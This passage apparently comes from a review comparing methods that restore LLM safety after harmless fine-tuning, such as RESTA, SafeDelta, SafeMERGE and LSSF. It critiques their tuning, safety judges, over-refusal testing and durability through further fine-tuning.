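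| Method | Unsafe rate | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 9.6% | 43.0% |
| Mixing | 8.2% | 43.3% |
| RESTA | 7.0% | 39.5% |
| SafeDelta | 4.3% | 31.2% |
| WSR-Tune | 4.7% | 44.4% |

RESTA was safer on average than mixing in safety examples, but less accurate. Mixing lowered the unsafe rate on all four Llama models but raised it from 3.6% to 6.7% on Qwen2.5 7B and from 5.4% to 8.5% on Gemma 2 9B. Some of this increase could come from the keyword search, since safety examples also change how a model words its refusals.

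SafeDelta had the lowest average unsafe rate, but on some models it may have achieved this by nearly undoing the fine-tuning. On Llama 2 13B, it scored 28.43% on GSM8K, the same as AsFT, an unrelated method that restrains the update during training. On Llama 2 7B, the two scored 19.8% and 19.7%, compared with 41.2% after ordinary fine-tuning. Two different methods would be unlikely to reduce a skill by the same amount unless both had returned the model almost to its starting point, which shrinking the update to zero would also do.

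Kim and colleagues leave the original models' scores out of these tables. Llama 3.1 8B solved 12.1% of the MATH problems after ordinary fine-tuning, whereas Lin and colleagues measured 50.3% for the same aligned model without any fine-tuning. The two tests may differ in prompts and scoring, but a gap this large suggests that the fine-tuning made the model worse at mathematics. If so, shrinking the update would improve both safety and accuracy, and a method could appear to preserve an improvement that fine-tuning never produced. A comparison therefore needs the original model's task score as well as its unsafe rate.

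Kim and colleagues also combined WSR-Tune with mixing. The average unsafe rate fell from 13.6% to 9.5% on Llama 2 7B and from 5.8% to 2.9% on Llama 2 13B, and accuracy rose slightly on both models.

### How evenly the teams tuned the methods

The *LSSF* experiments put RESTA at a particular disadvantage. They tested it at only one setting, with random deletion by DARE and a scaling coefficient of 1, whereas Bhardwaj and colleagues had used 0.5. For LSSF itself, they varied both the number of directions kept and the strength of the leading one. On Llama 3.1, RESTA lowered accuracy on Yahoo Answers from 63% to 25%, and the model failed to refuse most AdvBench requests, as one would expect if the vector were too strong. These results are therefore weak evidence that LSSF's cleaning step is necessary, especially as RESTA matched LSSF's accuracy and nearly matched its refusal rates on one of the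 Qwen2.5 tasks.

Djuhera and colleagues treated the competing methods more evenly, searching over coefficients and deletion rates for RESTA, thresholds for Safe LoRA, and four amounts of data for mixing. SafeMERGE still had more settings to adjust, including a threshold, a merging weight and a choice among four safety-trained models. For the telecom tasks, they reused thresholds from the earlier experiments and SafeMERGE kept its lead, so the lead is less likely to have come from tuning on each task. But they also ran Safe LoRA with the thresholds that had suited SafeMERGE, which may not have been the best ones for Safe LoRA.

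Measured unsafe rates also depend on the judge. Djuhera and colleagues and *LSSF* both used Llama Guard 3. When Ma and colleagues labelled 100 answers by hand, Llama Guard 3's labels agreed only moderately with theirs (a kappa of 0.42), while those of a classifier from the HarmBench benchmark agreed much better (0.78). Llama Guard 3 also gave unsafe rates 10 to 40 points higher than their combined verdict. The absolute rates in the tables may therefore be too high. The ranking of methods is more reliable if the judge makes similar mistakes for all of them, and Djuhera and colleagues' second judge, ShieldGemma, supports their ranking. Its rates for the maths and biomedical models were all within 1.3 points of Llama Guard 3's.

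### Harmless requests and other abilities

SafeMERGE and LSSF often made models safer than the original aligned versions. Some of the safety gain could be over-refusal, which neither Djuhera and colleagues nor *LSSF* tested. The repaired models kept answering mathematics and medical questions, but few of those questions resemble harmful requests.

A repair doesn't have to increase over-refusal, since Hazra and colleagues' method reduced it on Llama 2 and WizardMath. But they did not test the rival repairs on the same harmless requests, so this doesn't show which method is best. Running XSTest on each repaired model and on the original would add little extra work to any of these comparisons.

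Losses outside the fine-tuned task were small in Djuhera and colleagues' experiments. Mixing, Safe LoRA and SafeMERGE changed scores on IFEval and MMLU by no more than half a point compared with fine-tuning alone. Shrinking lowered them by up to 0.6 points and RESTA by up to 1.2. But for Llama 2, a loss could hardly have shown up on MMLU, because the original model scored only 23.6%, about what guessing would give. Hazra and colleagues had measured 46.9% for the same model.

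*LSSF* reports only task scores and refusal rates for its repaired models. But the whole vector from its jailbreak experiment cut the original aligned model's IFEval score by more than half, so other vectors may cause larger losses than the small ones in Djuhera and colleagues' experiments.

These results are also weak evidence of how well the models resist deliberate attacks, because Ma and colleagues found that merged models with similar unsafe rates on fixed prompts could differ greatly in resistance to adversarial ones.

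### Further fine-tuning after the repair

After a developer publishes a repaired model, someone else may fine-tune it again. Neither Djuhera and colleagues nor *LSSF* fine-tuned a repaired model a second time, so it's unclear how long the restored refusals would last in their models. They may not last long, because harmless fine-tuning weakened refusals even in the original aligned models, which had been through their developers' full alignment training, and a safety vector adds no obvious protection against further fine-tuning.

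The developer could add a saved vector again after each round of training. But if every addition removed as much skill as RESTA did in Djuhera and colleagues' tests, the model would keep little of what it had just learned. Mixing has a similar limitation because whoever runs the next round has to include safety examples again. *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning* applies Safe LoRA after a series of tasks, so it tests a repair made at the end, not whether an earlier repair lasts through further training. A direct test would fine-tune the repaired model and the original aligned model on the same new data, then compare how much each model's unsafe rate rises.

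### Model sizes and generations

The models in these comparisons have 3 to 14 billion weights, and most have 7 or 8 billion. Of the four works, only *LSSF* includes a 14-billion-weight model, Qwen2.5, but it tested only its own method at that size. After repair, the 3-, 7- and 14-billion-weight versions of Qwen2.5 all refused at least 93% of the requests in every test of harmful requests, and their task accuracies were within two points of one another. This suggests that LSSF works across that range, but not that it would keep an advantage over simpler methods. The researchers say they did not test larger models, such as the 405-billion-weight Llama 3.1, because of their budget.

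The models in the four comparisons' main results date from between 2023 (Llama 2) and September 2024 (Llama 3.2 and Qwen2.5). Even Kim and colleagues' 2026 tables use only models from those two years. Developers of newer models would have to choose their own scaling coefficients and thresholds, because these settings differed between Llama and Qwen models of about the same size and age.
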